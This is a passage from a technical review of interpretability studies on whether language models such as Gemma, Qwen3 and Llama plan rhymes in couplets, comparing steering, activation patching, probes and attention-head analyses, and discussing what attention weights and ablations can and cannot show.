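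Unlike in the newline experiment, the swap here applied to every position, including the one just before "coming", so the result doesn't show where the model held "fight" or whether the model needed to hold it from the start of the line. "Morning light" is also a familiar phrase, so raising "light" could have made "morning" more likely by association. The experiment used a single couplet. Repeating the swap at the newline alone would make the result easier to compare with the earlier one.

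### Words that are active but not planned

Other experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* show that words can appear in the lens for reasons other than planning. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean", almost none of which had appeared in the list. With lists of 80 words from one category, the lens showed nearly the whole category within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. A related word could appear at the newline in a couplet in the same way.

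The model can also keep a word active while writing about something else. When the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in the lens at several layers, but the model copied the sentence as instructed. The lens detected a word that the model represented for the task but didn't need to write.

A model's answer can depend on a word that never needs to appear in the text. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider". Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer to "6", so the representation of "spider" was a step in computing a different word.

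Some active words have no detectable effect on the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" at the question changed the language the model named, but it still continued the text in Spanish.

A high rank in the lens therefore shows that a word is available to the model, but not that the model planned it. The soldier couplet also meets the condition for forward planning, because the swap changed the last word, but "soldier" and "marched" could make "fight" active in any text about war. Comparing the couplet with a prose passage that has the same opening would show how much the rank of "fight" depends on the rhyme. Swapping "fight" for "battle", which fits the topic but not the rhyme, would show whether the model still tries to end the line with a rhyme for "night".

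## Where open-weight models hold the rhyme

The search for a rhyme plan in Claude required a transcoder, and when Jacopin repeated the search on small models, his results depended heavily on the transcoder and the features he chose. Two other studies needed no transcoder and tested much larger open-weight models. Maar and colleagues steered each model with averages of its own hidden states, and Ma and Rui replaced hidden states with those from another text. Both studies compared the last word of a couplet's first line, which cues the rhyme, with the newline after it.

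### Why the position matters

If a first line ends in "fright" and a researcher replaces the hidden state at that word in an early layer with one from a line ending in "fear", the rest of the computation runs almost as if the prompt had contained "fear". One of Ma and Rui's examples is very close to this. They replaced the state at "dark" with the state at "night" in the lowest layer, where the state contains little more than the word itself, and the model finished the couplet with "and then she saw a strange and eerie light".

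As with any intervention at the cue, an effect at the rhyme word therefore fits late lookup as well as planning.

The newline token is the same for every rhyme. If replacing its state changes the rhyme while the original rhyme word is still in the prompt, the model must have copied rhyme information to the newline, and later positions must use that copy.

The effect of changing the rhyme word's state also depends on the layer. Once other positions have read the word, changing its state in higher layers has no effect, so the layer where changes stop having an effect shows roughly where that reading ends.

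In Qwen-3, changing features at the end of the first line can change the rhyme, even though the larger models look it up late. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme-sound features there and amplified those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. Yet the circuits they traced in the larger models retrieve the rhyme from the first line only when the second is nearly over. Hanna and Ameisen also amplified the features that mark the approaching end of a line when the second line was only three tokens long. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two words earlier than usual.

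### A steering vector for each pair of rhymes

Maar and colleagues grouped words into 10 rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing". They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write first lines for each family, then used 85 of them to compute steering vectors and 20 to test the vectors. To steer from family A to family B at layer ℓ and position i, they compute

s(ℓ, i) = m × [mean of h(ℓ, i) over lines ending in B − mean of h(ℓ, i) over lines ending in A].

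Averaging over many lines mostly cancels their individual topics and leaves what lines in the same family share. With m = 1, the vector would move the average state for family A exactly onto the average for family B. Maar and colleagues used 1.5 because values slightly above 1 worked more consistently. They added the vector at a single token and had the model write the second line 50 times for each test line.

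They tested 20 pairs of rhyme families on 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 series, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tested nearly all the models in both a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

In almost every model, steering at the last word made the second line end in the new rhyme family about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. Only the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B fell well short, and they were also the worst at rhyming without steering. Maar and colleagues used the layer and position where steering worked best for each pair of families, so these rates show how well steering can work but not where a model normally holds the rhyme.

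Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. It worked in the middle layers of both the base and instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning does not produce the effect. Even in these models, it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information goes from the last word to the second line without passing through the newline.

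Gemma 3 27B could no longer rhyme well when attention to both the last word and the newline was blocked, but it still could when only one of them was blocked. The paper describes the block as stopping all information from a token to later positions. When only the last word was blocked, however, the newline presumably still had access to it, because the rhyme sound could not otherwise have reached the second line. If so, the newline holds a copy of the sound that is good enough to produce the rhyme, though the model can also rhyme without that copy.

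Jacopin repeated part of the steering experiment on three models and questioned whether the results can be compared across models. Steering Llama 3.2 3B reduced its rate of correct rhymes from 60% to 30%, as expected when a vector pushes the model away from the original rhyme. But steering Gemma 2 2B with m = 1 raised the rate by 20 percentage points. The vectors also ranged in length from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same m could disturb one model much more than another.

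The difference in length matters less than it appears to, because hidden states also differ in size between models and the vector is always scaled to the gap between two averages. The increase in Gemma 2 2B is harder to explain, though the two studies chose layers differently. Jacopin steered at a fixed layer about 80% of the way up the model, while Maar and colleagues searched all layers and found that steering at the last word typically worked in lower ones.

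### Reading the rhyme at the newline

Ma and Rui began by testing linear probes on ordinary text as a control. They had models continue passages from the Pile and trained the probes to predict the token k places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer of all three models did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

For the main test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and let each model write its own. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on the other 200. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the newline on average, but probes at the newline predicted it far more often than probes had predicted words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text.

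The control shows that hidden states don't carry this much information about distant words in every kind of text, but it leaves open whether the models had chosen a word, because the sound of "fright" alone narrows the next line's ending far more than ordinary text narrows the eighth word ahead. Ma and Rui compare their couplet probes with other positions and have no baseline given only the rhyme word.

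Probes did worse at the first token of the second line than at the newline, even though that token is closer to the target and the model has the same first line available there. For each model, Ma and Rui took the largest accuracy gap between the two positions across layers. In Gemma 3, this gap rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the confidence intervals included zero, but the largest model in each family had a clear gap.

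Taking the largest value across layers biases these estimates upwards, and larger models have more layers to choose from. With 200 test couplets, this bias could account for part of a gap of 0.11 but is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.38. Rhyme information therefore seems to be concentrated at the newline in large models.

### Replacing the state at the newline

Ma and Rui next patched activations between five pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word: "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain", "fright" and "fear". Since the words in each pair have similar meanings, a change of topic is unlikely to explain a change of rhyme. The prompts also included the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so a new state at the newline could not act simply by changing the next word, as happened when Jacopin injected features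 there.

They replaced the state at one position and one layer at a time, then sampled 20 completions for each pair. A completion counted as redirected if it rhymed with the last word of the other prompt.

In Gemma-3-27B, the effective position for replacing the state shifted from the rhyme word to the newline about halfway through the model's 62 layers. Replacing the state at the rhyme word worked very well in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30, where replacing the state at the newline began to work. The newline effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of completions took the other rhyme (95% interval: 48 to 78%). The interval is wide because the study had only five pairs, and their individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

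A simple account of this shift is that attention copies the rhyme from the last word to the newline around layer 30, mostly through a few heads. If a researcher changes the newline below that layer, attention still copies in the original rhyme later. If they change it above that layer, they replace the copied rhyme, and the second line follows the new one. Changing the rhyme word above that layer comes too late, because attention has already copied the rhyme.

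Ma and Rui raise the concern that, in their method, the newline might influence the rhyme only because researchers insert a state there. The loss of effect at the rhyme word also helps with this concern. When they change the state at the rhyme word in a high layer, the newline keeps its own state, and the completion still tends to follow the original rhyme. We would expect this if the model normally relied on the newline, but later positions could also have read the rhyme word directly in lower layers.

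In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, patching the rhyme word remained effective through the layers, and patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer. Ma and Rui also replaced a position's states at all layers at once, which makes the models easier to compare. The table shows how many of 100 completions used the other rhyme.

| Model | States replaced at the rhyme word | States replaced at the newline |
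|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

The 67 completions for Gemma-3-27B are good evidence of a stored rhyme. The original rhyme word was still in the prompt with its states unchanged, so the model could have looked it up, but the rhyme matched the newline rather than that word in two-thirds of cases. The 7 completions for Qwen3-0.6B are probably accidental rhymes, since even replacing the rhyme word had almost no effect on that model.

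Ma and Rui also checked whether merely disturbing a hidden state could produce these results. They replaced the state at the rhyme word with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and almost no completions used the other rhyme. They report these controls only for the rhyme word. In Gemma-3-27B, however, replacing the state at the comma between the rhyme word and the newline also had almost no effect.

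Five pairs are a small sample, so the researchers repeated the test with mean-difference steering on ten rhyme families, using 100 lines per family to compute the vectors. Steering at the newline of Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of completions between layers 30 and 40. Steering at the newline still had no detectable effect in the other two large models. The higher rate in Gemma may be partly due to the multiplier of 1.5, which moves the state further than the typical difference between two rhymes. Both methods found the newline effect in the same model and at the same depth.

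### Information that is present but unused

Gemma-3-12B shows most clearly that a hidden state can contain rhyme information that doesn't determine the model's rhyme. The model rhymes well, and probes at its newline were more accurate than probes at the next position, with a confidence interval for the difference that excluded zero. But replacing all the hidden states at the newline changed none of the 100 rhymes, while doing the same at the rhyme word changed 90.

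Passive attention accumulation would explain this, with the model attending back to the last word itself when it generates the rhyme. Jacopin's patching of Gemma 2 2B fits the same pattern, since swapping the newline's states did not significantly change the rhyme.

A model may be able to use the rhyme information at the newline even if replacing it has no effect. After the replacement, the original word still provides the original rhyme, and the model may rely more on that word than on the newline. Blocking attention to the word from the second line, but not from the newline, would show whether Gemma-3-12B has a usable backup copy of the rhyme at the newline. Maar and colleagues report attention blocking only for Gemma 3 27B, where replacing the newline's information was already known to have an effect.

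Ma and Rui also replaced states at the opening words of the second line, but this never produced the other rhyme in any model, even when they replaced the states at every layer. So in Gemma-3-27B, words such as "and hoped that" probably don't carry the rhyme forward. Later positions seem to read it from the newline instead. The model stores the rhyme before the second line begins but may not retrieve it until much later.

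### How similar results led to different conclusions

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a "universal mechanism" in models with at least 1 billion parameters. Ma and Rui conclude that only Gemma-3-27B causally relies on the rhyme information at its newline. Their results mostly agree, even though these conclusions sound incompatible.

| | Maar and colleagues | Ma and Rui |
|---|---|---|
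| Models | 23, with 1 to 32 billion parameters | 14, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters |
| Main intervention | Adding an average difference between rhyme families | Replacing a state with one from another prompt |
| Effect at the rhyme word | In almost all models | In most models, and in every family from about 3 billion parameters |
| Clear effect at the newline | Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
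| What the main claim requires | An early state that changes the rhyme, and intermediate words that prepare for it | An effect at the newline |

Both studies tested Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, and both found that the newline matters in Gemma 3 27B but not in Qwen3-32B. Ma and Rui found a newline effect in one model, while Maar and colleagues found it in two. These results do not contradict each other, because Ma and Rui did not test any Gemma 2 models.

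The papers differ mainly on whether the rhyme word can count as a planning site. Maar and colleagues treat steering at that word as evidence of forward planning. Ma and Rui's formal definition of a causally active planning site would also include the rhyme word, because replacing its state redirects the output. In their conclusions, however, they reserve the term "planning site" for the newline and describe models that respond only at the rhyme word as conditioning on it throughout generation.

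An effect at the newline is better evidence that a model stores a planned rhyme than an effect at the cue word, because the rhyme depends on the cue in any model that can rhyme. But a model without a newline effect could still be planning. It could choose "night" while processing "fright" and keep that choice in the middle layers at the same position. Replacing the state there would change both the cue and the plan, and neither study separates the two effects.

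Size alone doesn't explain which models use the newline. Gemma 2 9B does, while Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Ma and Rui suggest that both scale and architecture matter, but they leave open what distinguishes Gemma-3-27B.

Differences in tokenization probably don't explain why Maar and colleagues found no pronounced newline effect in Qwen or Llama. Those models combine a comma and the following newline into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate, but the first lines that Maar and colleagues print as examples end without a comma.

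### A stored sound or a stored word

Even the newline result in Gemma may show only that the model stored a sound. The sound "-ight" is already in the cue, so the model can store it at the newline by copying it, without deciding anything about the next line. To store "night" itself, the model would have to combine the sound with the topic and select a word that isn't in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues reported something closer to this when they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline in Claude.

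The main experiments in both studies cannot distinguish between a model representing a specific word and representing only a rhyme. Maar and colleagues average over lines with many different last words, which removes most of what is specific to any one word, and they count every word in the new rhyme family as a success. Ma and Rui's patching measure also counts any word with the other rhyme.

Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that seems to represent a sound more than a word. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after a first line with that rhyme, but not on the newline after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. When they started from a line ending in "weep" and steered along the difference between this feature and one for "-eep", the next line ended in "-ight" in 832 of 1,000 completions, with last words including "night", "bright" and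 "might". A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to "-ight" words but shows no special activity at the newline, and steering there has little effect.

In an appendix, Maar and colleagues tried to steer the model towards a particular word. They had Claude write 20 couplets ending in "night" and 20 in "light", with first lines that strongly suggested the intended word. They kept only the first lines that led the model to that word at least 80% of the time, which left a handful for each. From these, they computed a steering vector at the newline and tested it on 500 completions of "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Since "night" and "light" rhyme, a vector that encoded only the rhyme could not favour one over the other.

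Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Steering by rhyme family had a stronger effect in both models. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models, which would fit the stronger result in the larger Gemma and the word features in Claude. But the experiment used two models and one test line.

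The vector could also represent a topic rather than a chosen word. First lines that suggest "night" are likely to mention darkness or sleep, while those that suggest "light" are likely to mention lamps or dawn, so the difference between their averages could reflect those topics. Adding a topic would also make the associated word more likely at the end of the line. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need first lines that share a last word and closely match in topic but reliably lead to different endings. If swapping the newline's states between those lines also swapped the endings, the newline would have to contain more than the rhyme and the general topic.

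## What attention weights can and cannot show

In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme for the second line of a couplet comes mainly from the newline, while in most other models it comes from the last word of the first line. In both cases attention must carry the rhyme to a later position, because only attention moves information between positions. Attention weights are easy to obtain, since a model computes them for every head whenever it processes a text, but they measure only where a head attends, and the head's effect also depends on what it copies. A high weight on the newline just before the model writes "rabbit" therefore doesn't establish that the head is copying the rhyme.

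### Where a head attends and what it passes on

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula for one head:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Q, K and V contain the query, key and value vectors for each position, and d is the length of each query and key vector. The head computes Q, K and V from the hidden states, using a different learned matrix for each.

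For a single position i, the computation has two steps. The head first compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i, which gives the attention weights:

a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m) / √d), summed over all m ≤ i.

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head then uses them to average the value vectors and multiplies the result by an output matrix W:

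o(i) = Σ a(i, j) v(j)W.

The model adds o(i) to the hidden state at position i. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, while values and the output matrix determine what it passes on. Since each head has its own matrices, two heads can attend to the same word with the same weight but copy different information from it. For example, one can copy the word's sound and the other its topic.

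A hypothetical head in the carrot couplet shows how much attention weight and effect can differ. The model has written "His hunger was like a starving" and is choosing between "wolf" and "rabbit". Without this head, "wolf" scores 5.0 and "rabbit" scores 4.5. The head attends to two positions, and neither affects the score of "wolf".

| Position | Match, q·k / √d | Weight | Effect on "rabbit" at a weight of 1 | Actual effect on "rabbit" |
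|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "it" in "grab it" | 0 | 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 |

The head raises "rabbit" to 5.7, above "wolf". If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "rabbit" would rise from 38% to 67%. This change comes from the position with one-tenth of the weight, since the position with nine-tenths adds nothing to either word.

The first token still matters, because attention to an uninformative position can limit how much a head copies from elsewhere. If a researcher prevented the head from attending to the first token, all the weight would move to the token "it", and the score of "rabbit" would rise to 16.5. Real language models often give the first few tokens of a text a large share of their attention regardless of what those tokens mean. Researchers call this an attention sink, as Dangal and Shakya note in *Attention Degradation,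 Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026).

### Why a weight is not an intention

Attention weights can't show a planned word, because the model can attend only to positions that already exist. While the model is writing "His hunger was like", no position contains "rabbit". If the model has stored that word, it is in the hidden state of some other token, and a plot of the weights would show attention to that token.

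An attention weight measures how well a query matches a key compared with the other keys. A head may attend to a newline because the newline's representation encodes a rhyme, or because the head attends to line breaks in every text.

Suppose a head at "starving" gives the newline a weight of 0.8. If the newline holds a stored target, the head may be copying "rabbit". If the newline holds only the sound of "grab it", the head may be copying that sound. The newline may also carry the topic of carrots, in which case the head could raise the probability of "rabbit" by association. The weight would be 0.8 in each case. Even a model that uses late lookup could show the attention pattern expected from a stored plan, if a head attends to the newline throughout the line but affects the prediction only at the end.

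### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued over a more general version of this problem in 2019. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), that debate mostly concerned simple text classifiers based on recurrent networks, which had a single attention mechanism instead of a transformer's many heads and layers. If such a classifier rated a film review positive and attended mostly to the word "brilliant", people tended to treat its attention weight as the reason for the rating.

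In the first of two tests in *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change after a small change to the word's representation, and the other was the effect of leaving the word out. The attention weights did not correlate strongly with either measure, although those two measures correlated well with each other.

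Jain and Wallace then looked for different weights that would lead to the same prediction, and often found them. They shuffled the weights at random and also searched for the set that differed most from the original while keeping the output almost unchanged. In the couplet example, one could move the first token's weight of 0.9 to any other position that adds nothing to either word, and "rabbit" would still win by the same margin. They argued that if very different weights give the same output, the original weights can hardly explain it in a meaningful way.

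Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and measured the effect on their predictions. Higher weights were associated with larger effects in some respects, but in many cases a ranking based on gradients predicted the effects better than the weights did. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Kadem and Zheng's review describes these results more negatively than Serrano and Smith did.

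In the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had varied the attention weights independently of each other and of the parameters that compute them. Weights found this way may be ones that no trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention. They found some alternatives, so attention is not always a faithful explanation, but they concluded that the earlier experiments had not shown it to be useless.

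Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which correctly describe what the model used. Attention to "grab it" before a rhyme is highly plausible, since a human poet would look there too, but only an intervention can show whether it is faithful. *The elephant in the interpretability room* describes a method that makes the difference clear by training models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them. A plot of the attention weights then hides what the model uses.

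*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) noted that neither side had definitive theoretical support and that both had relied mainly on experiments. Later that year, Naim and Asher argued in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that the formal case against attention was mistaken. They isolated the part of the attention matrix that affects the output, which they called efficient attention, and reported that it has a causal role in the model's predictions. Their position is compatible with the couplet example, where only a tenth of the weight is relevant.

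### Learning which heads to trust

Researchers have more recently studied when attention weights can predict the result of an intervention. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) wanted to identify which parts of a text led a language model to write a given sentence. They counted a part as influential if removing it made the sentence less likely. Measuring this effect directly requires many runs of the model for every sentence, so they tried to predict it from the attention weights of the original run.

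Simply averaging the weights over all heads had worked for some models and failed badly for others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead gave each head its own coefficient:

influence of part s = Σ c(head) × A(head, s),

where A(head, s) is the total weight that the head gives to the tokens in s, averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence. To learn the coefficients, they masked random halves of the text and adjusted c until the formula predicted how the sentence's probability changed. They used 2,000 examples and masked each one 32 times, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new sentence required no further masking.

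An example from Phi-3.5-mini shows why the heads need different coefficients. The model was listing the distances of a kicker's three field goals from a report of an American football game. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the numbers 27, 21 and 25 in the report, while two other heads attended to parts of the report that seemed unrelated to the answer.

With learned coefficients, attention weights predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that repeat the masking for every new sentence, and better than gradients or plain averages. The coefficients worked almost as well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned them from a general set of instructions as when they used examples of the task itself. The weights therefore contain reliable information about influence, but researchers need interventions to find out which heads provide it.

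This method could help find the text that a rhyme depends on, but it would not show whether the model had planned the rhyme. It would probably identify "grab it" as influential in any model that rhymes, whether the model had stored a target or looked up the sound at the last moment. If it also identified the newline, it would not show whether the newline contained a word, a sound or a topic.

### Redistributing attention and measuring behaviour

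If attention limits how well a model can use earlier text, adding attention in the right places should help. Dangal and Shakya tested this with function tokens, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation. They added a constant to the match score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. At the highest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%. In OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, it rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

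The change did not significantly improve GPT-2 or the smallest Llama 3.2 model. A larger Llama model did worse, though this result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but lost up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the overall effect was close to zero.

Dangal and Shakya found that inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed the models' later predictions less than inserting random words. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, the commas lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.007, and the random words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive. The comparison is imperfect because the random words were also inserted at random places, but the conclusion fits the results from Gemma-3-27B, where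 replacing the newline's hidden state changes the rhyme.

The redistribution experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five places back, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They also changed every head at once, so disruption to the other heads could have cancelled a benefit from the few that carry useful information.

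To support their argument, they had models recall a name from a text that contained three similar distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for the one-billion-parameter Llama model. Attention also declines more slowly with distance in OPT-1.3B, so the result seems to match what the decline in attention would predict, although they present it as the opposite. Two models are too few to establish a relationship in either direction.

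### Two heads in Gemma 2 9B

Rhymes offer a more precise test, because researchers can change what particular heads pass on and see which word follows. Maar and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 9B, one of the two models they could steer strongly at the newline. They added a vector for a new rhyme at the newline in layer 27 and looked for heads in later layers that read from its direction. Two heads stood out, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31.

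At every token of the second line, both heads attend almost only to the last word of the first line and the newline after it. But they contribute significantly to the next word only at some positions, usually towards the end.

The value vectors at the end of the first line stay the same while the model writes the second. If the attention weights also stay the same, the heads add nearly the same vector at every position in the second line. The rhyme mostly affects the model's choices near the end of that line, and in that case the difference must arise in how later layers combine the vector with the rest of the hidden state. Maar and colleagues found that MLP layers 30 to 39 convert the copied information into predictions of particular words. A plot of the weights would wrongly suggest that the model uses the rhyme equally throughout the line.

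To test the two heads, Maar and colleagues took second lines whose wording changes under steering and cut them off just before the first difference. They ran the model on this text without steering, but replaced the two heads' output at the last token with their output from the steered run. They then compared the scores of the first token of each continuation. In the table below, a negative difference favours the original wording and a positive one the steered wording.

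| End of the second line so far | Original / steered continuation | No steering | Full steering | Two heads patched | Share of the effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| … for years, enduring | every trick / sun and rain | −2.60 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| … upon the floor, | in vain / quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| Soaring above | where true joy will sing / bathed in golden light | −14.50 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
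| … legends, though the | day and the night / the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

The share is the change produced by patching divided by the change produced by steering. For the first line, that is (4.61 + 2.60) / (5.48 + 2.60), or 89%. In the last line, patching the two heads recovers 66% of the effect, but the original token is still more likely than the steered one. Considering only those two tokens, the steered one has a probability of about 26% after patching, compared with 72% under full steering. Recovering a large share of the effect may therefore not be enough to change the text.

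These four lines are a small sample, and a favourable one, because Maar and colleagues chose positions where steering had changed the predictions considerably. They also chose the heads for their response to the steering vector. The experiment is good evidence that the two heads can carry information about a rhyme from the end of the first line to the middle of the second, where it affects the words before the rhyme. It is weaker evidence of how much the heads contribute in an ordinary couplet, with no steering vector added.

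### Five heads in Gemma-3-27B

The heads in Gemma 2 9B bring the rhyme into the second line. Ma and Rui studied an earlier step in Gemma-3-27B, in which attention copies the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the newline. Replacing the output of any single head at the newline had no measurable effect, so to find the heads involved, they ranked those in layers 27 to 45 by how much attention weight each gives to the rhyme word when the model processes the newline.

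Three heads attended almost exclusively to the rhyme word, with weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95. Several others had weights between 0.35 and 0.55. Ma and Rui then simultaneously replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with those from a prompt with a different rhyme, and counted how many completions used that rhyme.

Using the top three heads redirected almost no completions. Using the top five redirected 46%, and including up to ten made little further difference. Replacing the entire hidden state at the newline in the best layer had redirected 63%.

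Replacing the three heads with the highest weights therefore did not change the rhyme. The rhyme changed only after replacing two more heads, which must have had considerably lower weights. The first three may still matter. The signal for the new rhyme at the newline may have to outweigh the signal for the old one, which the other heads still supply, and three heads may fall just short. Replacing only the fourth and fifth heads would show whether they are sufficient without the first three, but Ma and Rui do not report this combination.

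The result also shows that weights can help narrow the search for important heads. Ma and Rui used the ranking to find a set of five that matters among all the heads in 19 layers, while sets of randomly chosen heads had no effect. But a head's place in the ranking was a poor guide to what it could do.

### Path patching

Replacing a head's output with the output from another prompt can change more than the intended information. In that other run, the new rhyme word has also affected the comma, the newline and every head's query, and any of these may have influenced the output. Path patching isolates one route. Ma and Rui wanted to test the route from the rhyme word, through the chosen heads, to the newline and then to the text. They did this in two stages:

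1. They ran the original prompt with only the hidden state at the rhyme word replaced, and recorded what the chosen heads then produced at the newline.
2. They ran the original prompt again with nothing changed at the rhyme word, and inserted the recorded outputs at the newline.

The second run leaves the original rhyme word unchanged, so the new rhyme can enter only through the chosen heads. Those heads can only have gotten it from the rhyme word's position.

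After patching the same five heads, 57% of completions used the new rhyme, nearly as many as the 63% obtained by replacing the whole hidden state. Patching more heads lowered the rate, to 47% with ten heads and 32% with 15. Patching the MLP layers at the newline instead had no effect, so attention transfers the rhyme.

With only five pairs of prompts, chance could easily explain why the stricter method had a larger effect than simple patching (57% versus 46%). The 90% figure is uncertain for the same reason, and Ma and Rui report that its confidence interval extends beyond 100%. More pairs would also show whether these heads copy every rhyme or only some.

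Path patching explains how the rhyme reaches the newline, but not which heads later retrieve it from there.

### Blocking attention

Patching a head changes the information it passes on, while attention blocking stops attention from carrying any information from one position to another. This is usually done by setting the match score between the two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the weight becomes zero. The remaining weights increase so that they still add up to 1.

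How much we can learn from blocking attention to a passage depends on how much of the model the block covers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mask a passage in all heads and layers, which removes its direct influence and anything that other positions would have copied from it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a much narrower version as an alternative to deleting passages from a chain of thought that takes little compute. This version sets the weights on a passage to zero in a single layer and recomputes only the last part of the model. Information that spread from the passage in lower layers remains available, so blocking an essential passage could still have little effect.

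Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme when Maar and colleagues blocked only the last word or only the newline, so testing either position alone would have made it seem unimportant. But its second lines led up to their rhymes best when both positions were available, so having both was of some use.

Blocking can also make a token seem to matter when it doesn't, because the other weights readjust. In the couplet example, blocking the first token would raise the score of "rabbit" by 10.8, even though that token contributes nothing to the word. A more targeted test would keep all the weights fixed and replace only the value vector at one position, for example with its average over many texts. This removes most of what is specific to that text without shifting the head's attention to other positions.

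### Compensation by other components

Removing an attention head often has less effect than one would expect from its normal contribution. Kadem and Zheng cite a 2019 study that removed each of the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, and found that most of them made little difference. One reason is that several heads may copy the same information. Another is that later components seem to compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

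Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent repair is a side effect of components that were already counteracting the removed one. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of "rabbit" and a later component subtracts a third of whatever the head adds, so together they raise the score by 2. If a researcher removes the head, the later component has nothing to subtract, and the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The later component's contribution rises from −1 to 0, which looks like compensation even though the component is following the same rule as before.

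To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four models with seven to nine billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the signal for the answer. They varied that signal gradually, using pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail. A setting of λ = 1 leaves the neuron as it was, λ = 0 puts it halfway between its values for the two statements, and λ = −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct answer, and fitted a straight line:

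support = b + gλ.

If a component only switched on once the signal was lost, its support would stay level and then rise. If it always worked against the signal, its support should instead follow a line with a negative slope g. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three settings predicted two other settings well. Ahmad and colleagues had selected the listed components for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Nobody has yet tested the rhyme heads in this way.

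Setting a component to zero is a poor way to remove information, as the same scale shows. If a neuron has the value 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart, the neutral value is 3. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −3 for the true statement, far beyond the value for the false one. For the false statement, it corresponds to λ = 3, which strengthens the original signal. Ma and Rui avoid this problem by inserting outputs that the model produced for another rhyme.

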